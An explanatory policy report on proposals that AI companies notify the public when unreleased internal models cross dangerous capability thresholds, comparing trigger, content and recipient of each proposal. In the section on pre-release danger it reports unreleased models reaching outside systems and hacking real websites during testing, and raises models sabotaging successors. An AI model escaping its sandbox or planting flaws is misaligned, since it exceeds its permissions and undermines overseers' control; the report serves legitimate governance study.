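# Telling the Public When Internal AI Models Cross Capability Thresholds

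## What is an internal model, and what would it mean to notify the public about one?

An internal model is an AI model that a company has trained, and may be using, but has not released to the public. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, usually have at least one. Their staff use it to write software, run experiments and generate training data, while the public uses older or weaker models.

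People outside an AI company usually learn what a model can do when it goes on sale. Several researchers have proposed that the public should learn sooner if an internal model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems, or to take over the research that produces better AI. A public notice is a statement to everyone, not only to a government, that an internal model has reached or may have reached one of these thresholds.

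### From training to release

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer saves snapshots along the way, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which testers use to find out the worst the model could do.

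Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, has a better documented history than most models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. The purpose was to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's teams and outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model. On April 7 the company published the system card and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, but did not release it generally.

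The middle stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly separates research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) from internal deployment, and internal from external deployment.

These stages can overlap. A company can sell a model and also run it internally with the filters off and with access to the company's code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts that as internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged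 work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, regardless of who else can use it. The unreleased model is the central case for public notice, because outsiders can at least test a model they can buy.

### Why a model can be dangerous before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that a developer can put the public at risk merely by having a powerful model or using it in-house. Testing before sale is early enough for cars, because the danger comes from driving them, but on this argument it is not early enough for powerful AI.

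Theft is the clearest case. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model and train away its safeguards. METR points out that this risk begins when the weights exist and continues even if the company stops using them. Delaney and colleagues add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. So secrecy does not obviously make theft more likely, but it does mean that nobody outside the company knows there is a new model to steal.

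Employees and contractors are another source of risk because they may have access to helpful-only versions of a model, which assist with requests a public product would refuse. Delaney and colleagues list bioweapons development and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible misuses.

An internal model may also act in ways nobody asked for. Internal models often work close to the training infrastructure, the security controls and the weights themselves. When Stix and colleagues described this in 2025, they called much of it speculative because there was no public evidence about what access companies gave their models. Such evidence existed by the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. This was part of the Hugging Face hack,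 named after the model-sharing platform that was its victim. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic had noticed none of this until the retrospective review. Both cases arose during testing, which is supposed to happen before a model can do harm.

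The last risk is that, if internal models do more and more of the research, work may move faster than people can check it. A model that helps to write training code or produces training data can also pass flaws on to its successors, by accident or by sabotage. And if a model is very good at AI research, the company has reason to keep it from competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded the general point in November 2026, telling the news site Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

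### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it looks for them, and what safeguards each one requires. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability the company describes in advance.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in simplified form, is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic plans automatic filters against dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security. The threshold exists to trigger those safeguards. Proposals for public notice would also require the company to tell the public when a model reaches it.

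Some thresholds apply before release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", it needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to sell it. OpenAI must therefore already judge whether a model in development has reached the "Critical" threshold, and a duty to notify the public would require it to publish that judgement.

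The companies write these documents themselves and revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own in August. A statement that a model "crossed the threshold" is hard to interpret unless the company identifies the policy version and explains the threshold in ordinary words.

### How long the public goes without knowing

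In the AI Futures Project's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He offered no data for this, and the companies hold most of the relevant dates, but a few cases are public.

The older ones fit his range or exceed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* says GPT-4 finished pretraining about seven months before release, and that OpenAI kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. OpenAI's voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, was ready in late 2022, and the company told the public about it in early 2024.

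More recent gaps look shorter. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks, from February 24 to April 7, before announcing it. The gap for GPT-5 was at least three weeks, which is how long METR had access before launch, but OpenAI may well have been testing it for longer. Redwood Research attributes the shorter gaps to competition, which pushes companies to release a model soon after training and evaluating it. On that view, employees no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do.

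These figures measure the delay from different starting points. Kokotajlo's figure starts when the capability exists, the six weeks for Mythos Preview start when staff could use it, and the seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pretraining. An early version of Mythos Preview must have existed before February 24 for Anthropic to review it, so the full delay was longer than six weeks, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. The public usually seems to have been between several weeks and most of a year behind.

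Events later in 2026 complicate Redwood's point about competition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it used heavily in-house and had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory versions. It disclosed the model in a risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of a developer's models. The report covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication. Model 2's lead depends on the measure used. Mowshowitz noted that it led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released.

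By November the gap had apparently widened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Anonymous sources cannot establish the size of the gap, but they are not the only evidence for it. An unreleased research version of Claude had just produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If companies do stop releasing their best models, no later release will close the gap, and the public will learn about those models only through a disclosure or a leak.

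### What a notice is not

Discussions of public notice often run it together with other acts, some of which are much more costly or dangerous.

A developer can tell the public what a model can do without releasing it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview publicly but gave only a few partners access. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, notes that OpenAI did something comparable in 2025, when it announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard in the leading school mathematics competition and said it would not release that model for months.

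A notice also doesn't require publishing the weights or the training methods. Kokotajlo once saw openness as a single scale from secrecy to open weights. He came to favour a position in between, in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and scientists can criticise the argument for their safety, "and yet terrorists don't have access to the weights." METR compares this to software flaws, where responsible disclosure does not mean announcing each flaw as soon as someone discovers it.

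An incident report describes something that has happened, whereas a notice describes what a model can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* combined the two in August 2026, mentioning the Hugging Face incident and, "separately", preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A weak model can cause an incident if its sandbox is badly sealed, and a very dangerous model may never have caused one. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) was asking about incidents when he pressed Anthropic on how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Even a complete answer would not have shown how capable the company's best model was.

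Privately briefing a government is the hardest of these to separate from public notice, because it is arguably the better channel for some facts. Delaney and colleagues want details of defences against malicious insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them could guide the insiders. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and leave the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. But a briefing alone does not inform the public. In *Training AGI in Secret*, Kokotajlo fears a project whose dangers are known only to company leaders and a few people in the executive branch, a case in which the government has been told but citizens have not.

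### Two kinds of threshold

A notice could be about a dangerous capability, mainly in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons, or about the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D). Citizens would learn quite different things from these two kinds of notice.

A dangerous-capability notice identifies a particular hazard. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed its finding about Astra before release and explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who runs a hospital's computers can act on that by patching faster or pressing suppliers to do so, even without knowing which flaws the model would find. In a simpler example from METR, people who know that a company has a model able to produce photorealistic images of any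 scene can be suitably distrustful of images, which makes them harder to fool.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for automated AI research partly because such research, though it gives nobody a weapon directly, could on its own speed up progress until all the other threats develop very quickly. A notice that a model had crossed this threshold would therefore mean that schools, legislatures and security agencies that had planned on several years to prepare might have much less time.

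This second kind of crossing is also harder to see from outside. Once a model is on sale, independent testers can probe its hacking skills, but to judge how far research has been automated, they would also need to know how much computing power the company gives internal models, how long those models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to disclose all three. Anthropic has disclosed some related information that customers could not have learned by using Claude. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not, it believed, twice as fast.

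## Who has proposed public notice, and what did each ask for?

In October 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo published four joint proposals in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), one of which is public notice in its simplest form. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April after losing hope that it would handle very powerful AI responsibly. He had supported SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September, while Ball had criticised it. They never settled that disagreement, but they agreed that outsiders knew little about what AI companies were building.

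### A notice of the bare fact

Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that a lab tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability". The lab's own safety plan would determine what counts as one. To protect its trade secrets, the lab would disclose that the model had reached the capability but not how. The lab could also stay anonymous by reporting through the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

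Their other measures would give the public some context for the notice and a way to enforce it. Companies would publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, along with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts and would not need a regulator's approval. Whistleblower protections would cover employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law. Ball and Kokotajlo thought each of the four measures could work either as a law or as a voluntary commitment.

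Ball gave an example of a trigger for public notice in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast interview about the proposals. Anthropic's policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), and its models were at ASL-2. If Anthropic saw a model reach ASL-3 for the first time and was convinced of the result, the public would hear about it and learn that the abilities associated with that level might be coming. Ball also wanted every lab to publish a safety plan, because a lab without one would have nothing to measure its models against. Most labs, but not all, had done so by then.

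Because the proposal uses the company's own thresholds, legislators don't have to define a dangerous capability. But this also lets the company decide when it must notify the public. It can postpone notice by raising a threshold in the next version of its policy, and the proposal has no rule against that.

Ball and Kokotajlo supported the same measure for nearly opposite reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years of AI. He wanted companies largely to govern themselves, and hoped that better public information would improve the incentives of managers, employees and policymakers. Kokotajlo wanted government and the public, rather than the companies, to make decisions about frontier AI, and he thought that transparency now would lead to more competent regulation later.

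They did not propose government inspections. Ball would rely on employees, who could go privately to the government if their company broke its published plan. He called this a bet that many of the perhaps 250 people who really matter at these companies would be honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo thought whistleblower protections were worth having but warned that a company could push out likely whistleblowers or exclude them from important decisions. The host, Nathan Labenz, doubted that companies would consistently follow the rules in good faith and also wanted mandatory third-party testing.

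By February 2026 Ball himself was dissatisfied with disclosure alone. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that nobody could verify whether frontier labs complied with their own plans. He compared this to a law requiring Walmart to report its income in a world without auditors, where Walmart could comply by publishing a number the public had no way to check. Threshold notices are even harder to check, because the most serious violation is failing to issue one. If a year passes without a notice, outsiders cannot tell whether no model crossed a threshold or a company failed to report one that did.

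### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo asked for much more in April 2025, in his AI Futures Project essay on the secret training of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He wanted chief executives to begin with a public promise. Each would acknowledge that secretly training AGI, if it proved possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and would undertake not to do it. Companies would then make commitments, which governments could back with regulation or executive orders, so that nobody could train AGI in secret without visibly breaking them. He gave three examples:

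- Once a company's models reach set scores on certain benchmarks, it posts a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get heavily monitored access to all the models that the company still uses internally, so that they can look for failures and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites public comment. Its employees may criticise the safety case online without clearing their posts first.

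Under Kokotajlo's proposal, a single crossing starts a permanent flow of information, whereas in the 2024 proposal each crossing produces one announcement. The outside researchers could also notice if the leaderboard did not match the models they were using. Kokotajlo did not name the benchmarks or the scores, and he said he was less confident in any particular set of policies than in his account of the danger.

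Before he came to favour openness, he thought that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the winner might be whoever cut corners on safety or was most willing to use AGI to seize power. He believed the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that the race was happening anyway, and if rivals are already going about as fast as they can, an announcement won't speed them up much. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American labs were doing whether or not the American public knew. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The second was that he had underestimated the problem of concentration of power. He came to think that events would be chaotic enough to tempt even well-meaning leaders to abuse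 their control over AGI, so he no longer believed it was enough for the right people to win.

The argument about racing assumes that rivals are already working almost as hard as they can, a judgement for which Kokotajlo gave no data. If a notice could still persuade a competitor to buy more chips or shorten its safety testing, his old objection would regain some of its force. The argument about power would not be affected, because it concerns what the winners might do with AGI rather than how quickly they get there.

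### Telling governments first

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), also from April 2025, proposed the main alternative. It asked developers to report quickly to their "home governments", so an American company would tell the US government and a Chinese company would tell the Chinese government. The phrase suits a group that included researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University as well as at Western organisations. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

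Clymer and colleagues set a very high threshold for disclosure, and they accept that AI may never cross it. It requires AI agents that could rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, to the point where the resulting system could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

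They also define a lower threshold, at which AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it if giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. At that point, they recommend that developers understand how their systems are being trained and tested, and watch for agents misusing computing power. They recommend disclosure only at the higher threshold, so a company could hand most of its research to AI before it was expected to tell anyone.

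Once the higher threshold applies, developers would report any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or increases, including risks they observe in models used only in-house. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could test internal models continuously, interview technical staff, and perhaps gain new powers to intervene at short notice.

The case for telling governments first is that it gives them more time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how long governments have between learning of a capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before external deployment and could not track which models companies were using internally. A confidential report would inform people with the authority to act about those models, while keeping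 sensitive details from attackers.

Reporting only to the government would still leave citizens uninformed, as Kokotajlo feared, but it is compatible with public notice. The anonymous route in the 2024 proposal also involves a report to a government agency, which then tells the public. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds set out what responsible developers should be ready to do, but others would have to write any binding rule.

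### Regular reports on automated research

Most of the 2026 proposals are about the automation of AI research, and most would replace a one-off notice with regular reporting. Much of the discussion concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require companies to publish reports describing, among other things, how they track progress towards RSI, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors would periodically check the measurements and report to CAISI. The public would therefore learn how a company measures its progress, but not necessarily the results. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to evaluate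 the most capable models before release and developers to publish the findings, but this would not cover models that are never released.

Three months later, OpenAI went further, writing in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It presented this as the position it had already taken in the blueprint, although under the blueprint the measurements go to CAISI. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing without a legal requirement, as far as security and proprietary information allow.

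The same post gives some idea of what such tracking could look like. OpenAI announced that it had met a goal from the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

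This is far more informative than a one-line notice, but OpenAI chose the goal, the measures and the publication date. The "intern" was a research target, not a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, so reaching it did not by itself require new safeguards. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary, and readers had no comparable figures from other companies. OpenAI took up the lack of comparable figures on September 21 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols across countries.

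The Institute for Progress, a think tank, took a different position on whether disclosure should be compulsory. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Its 23 recommendations include a long list of information that companies should publish. Some of it concerns AI in general, such as how much each part of the training process contributes to progress. The part closest to public notice concerns individual companies, which would disclose how far their internal models outperform their public ones, how often a person reviews or corrects the AI's work on each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people.

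These disclosures would be voluntary and not tied to any particular event. The Institute wants employees to press their leaders to share the information, and industry bodies to make sharing the norm, as it was when OpenAI published the details of GPT-3 in 2020. It would reserve legal mandates for information about how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur, how they protect whistleblowers, and how they intend their models to behave.

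That division is a little odd, because the Institute considers information about a company's automation of research to be of "extraordinary public interest", enough to outweigh commercial sensitivity, yet it would leave each company free to withhold that information, even if it was alarming. The Institute probably made this choice because it favours policies that impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small and that avoid creating a regulatory apparatus open to misuse.

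One bill that the Institute describes, the AI Incident Reporting Act, contains an explicit trigger. Introduced in June 2026, it would require a report to the government on an internal-only model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research. Read literally, "unprompted" leaves a large gap, because a model that automates research on its developer's instructions might not qualify.

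### Opening the research or the model

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, now proposes much more than his 2025 essay did. Its plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together includes what it calls total research transparency. Frontier developers would open nearly all of their research to the public as it happens, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. The weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay inside the data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models, including versions still in training.

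Nobody would need a threshold notice under those conditions, because outsiders could test a model almost as soon as its developer could. The AI Futures Project accepts that many algorithms would leak to covert projects, but considers badly informed regulation the greater danger. It also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea. The proposal requires an international agreement that does not exist, whereas a single company could issue a notice now.

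A more modest proposal, internal model transparency, would require a lab that starts using a model internally to offer the same model to researchers at rival labs, and possibly to trusted outside evaluators, but would not include the public. This is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research, since a company gains less from building the best AI researcher if its competitors can use it too. Internal use is also an easier trigger to apply than a capability threshold, because no regulator has to judge whether the model is dangerous.

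Companies could get around the rule by handing over a weakened copy of the model or charging an absurd price for the real one. The rule might also speed up AI progress at first by helping companies that had fallen behind. Citizens would hear about the model only if a rival or an evaluator decided to tell them.

### What AI researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

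Almost all the interviewees favoured some kind of transparency, but they disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Some thought that a red line precise enough to measure would no longer correspond to the danger it was meant to represent. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a red line might be set too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be useful. One non-profit researcher told the interviewers, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines."

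Like a red line, public notice requires a threshold, which is hard to define. But a badly placed threshold does less harm when it only triggers a notice. If it is too low, the public hears about a model that turns out not to matter much, whereas a red line at the same level could stop valuable research.

Participants in the interviews most often suggested mandatory reporting on the automation of AI research, more visibility into internal deployments, and meaningful human oversight. A company could meet the reporting requirement with a confidential report to a regulator, so the interviews do not show that researchers support *public* notice in particular. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

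Field and colleagues also report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the detailed results, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The lower figure seems safer to use. The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews cited the companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason to expect release.

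The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through referrals or professional contacts. People who agree to spend an hour discussing automated AI research probably take it more seriously than those who decline. The study is therefore better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

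### The proposals side by side

Only Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal ties a one-off public announcement directly to a capability threshold. The others differ in what triggers the notice, who receives it or how much information it contains.

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Voluntary or legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo in TIME, October 2024 | First sight of a major new capability under the lab's own safety plan | The fact, without the method | The public, possibly through a government institute | Either |
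| Kokotajlo for the AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Set benchmark scores for the leaderboard | Best internal scores, model access, safety case | The public; at least 10,000 researchers for access | Both |
| Clymer and colleagues, April 2025 | AI that can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Potentially catastrophic risks, including from internal models | Home governments | Recommendation, binding nobody |
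| OpenAI, June 2026 | None; periodic | Tracking methods for the public, RSI measurements for CAISI | The public and CAISI | Legal |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | None; continuing | Automation of research, and the gap between internal and public models | The public | Voluntary, with legal duties for risk management and incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None; continuing | Progress towards RSI | The public | Legal, with voluntary reports meanwhile |
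| Total research transparency, 2026 | None; immediate | Nearly all research, but not the weights | The public | International agreement |
| Internal model transparency, 2026 | Internal deployment | Use of the model itself | Rival labs, perhaps evaluators | Legal |

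## How would a company know that a threshold has been crossed?

Any notice tied to a threshold depends on someone deciding that a model has reached it, and at present that is the developer. Its staff run tests, specialists interpret the results, and executives decide whether they mean the model has crossed the threshold. Judging whether a model is dangerously capable at hacking takes a good deal of discretion, and judging how far AI has automated AI research takes even more, because the company has to measure the pace of its own work as well as the model's skill.

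### Tests, experts and a decision

OpenAI went through these steps within a few days in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests of the unreleased model Astra had shown large gains in cybersecurity and autonomous programming. OpenAI weighed those results and expert assessments, concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and told the public the next day.

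Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find flaws that nobody has yet reported and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems in real use, with no human help;
- invent a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

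Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many", how well defended they must be, and when a strategy is new. A developer also can't test attacks on working hospitals or banks, so its testers have to use stand-ins, and specialists then judge whether success there would carry over to real systems.

At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy's wording.

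In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It thought that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That reasoning is sensible, but the change leaves outsiders with no fixed score to check the company's conclusion against. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when the wording doesn't quite cover it.

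### "Meets" and "cannot rule out"

When a company says it cannot rule out that a model meets a threshold, it is making a claim about its evidence, which is much weaker than claiming that the model meets the threshold.

Tests can show that a model has a capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test system has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools, bad instructions or too little time. A company that waits until it can say a model "meets" the threshold therefore needs a convincing success before it speaks. If it instead speaks up whenever it has no convincing argument that the model falls short, it will do so earlier, but it will sometimes raise an alarm over a model that turns out to be below the threshold.

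OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to act on. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It confirmed the finding the following month. In June 2025, OpenAI had given a warning at an even earlier stage, when its models were only approaching the High threshold for biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing.

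Anthropic's 2024 revision had a similar rule. It required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so a lack of proof would count against the model.

This rule becomes harder to satisfy as models improve, because they saturate the available tests, meaning they get nearly everything right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives several examples. Models went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, where models have to reproduce the results of published research. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

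*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review for security readers, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated. A saturated test cannot distinguish a model just below a threshold from one far above it. If developers don't find harder tests, they may have to say "cannot rule out" about every new model, and readers will learn little from the phrase.

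### When has AI automated AI research?

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company evaluates models only on AI research, which it thinks suits current models best and is easier to assess.

There are two ways to cross the threshold, which can be called replacement and acceleration. Replacement means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A company can't observe this directly without taking its researchers off the job, so it has to estimate what would happen if it did.

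The acceleration threshold has more conditions. Anthropic must observe, or expect, AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate. It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. And the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

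A footnote to the policy works through what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses for training and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Its "effective" scale-up is then 3 × 3 = 9, as if it had used nine times the computing power with the old methods. Double the rate of progress means two normal years of progress in one, so the factors multiply:

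9 × 9 = 81

A company that reached 18-fold growth in a year would have doubled the usual multiple but not the rate of progress, because 18-fold growth is only about a third more than a normal year's progress on this scale.

In this example, if computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the researchers would have to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

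Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing power matter equally and only labour increases, output rises with the square root of labour, so a company needs four to nine times the labour to get two to three times the output. New ideas also become harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones, so she estimates that after several months of faster progress it would need perhaps ten times the labour.

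She calls this very uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on the weights. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, tripling the output would take about five times the labour rather than nine. But under either assumption, doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's productivity, a distinction that Anthropic's policy also draws.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed the case where AI dramatically speeds up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. It intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

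That is a reasonable choice for a company asking whether progress is about to accelerate out of control, but it is less suited to deciding when to tell the public. If its rate of progress stayed the same, a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research, and risk passing hidden flaws from one model to the next, without crossing the acceleration threshold. A lower threshold would help. Anthropic's March 2025 version had one, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. The July 2026 version has only the higher threshold, with a remark that earlier or more easily measured ones might be sensible.

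Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it has separate ones for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. They resemble Anthropic's two routes, except that Google reports whether each has been reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, found in October 2026 that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google would report a crossing by the end of 2027. The model card covers only Gemini 4 Argon, so it doesn't show whether Google is using a stronger model internally.

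### Anthropic's figures

*When AI builds itself* contains most of the numbers people quote about automated research at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks this count is conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other software generated. The figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, but people may still decide what that code should do.

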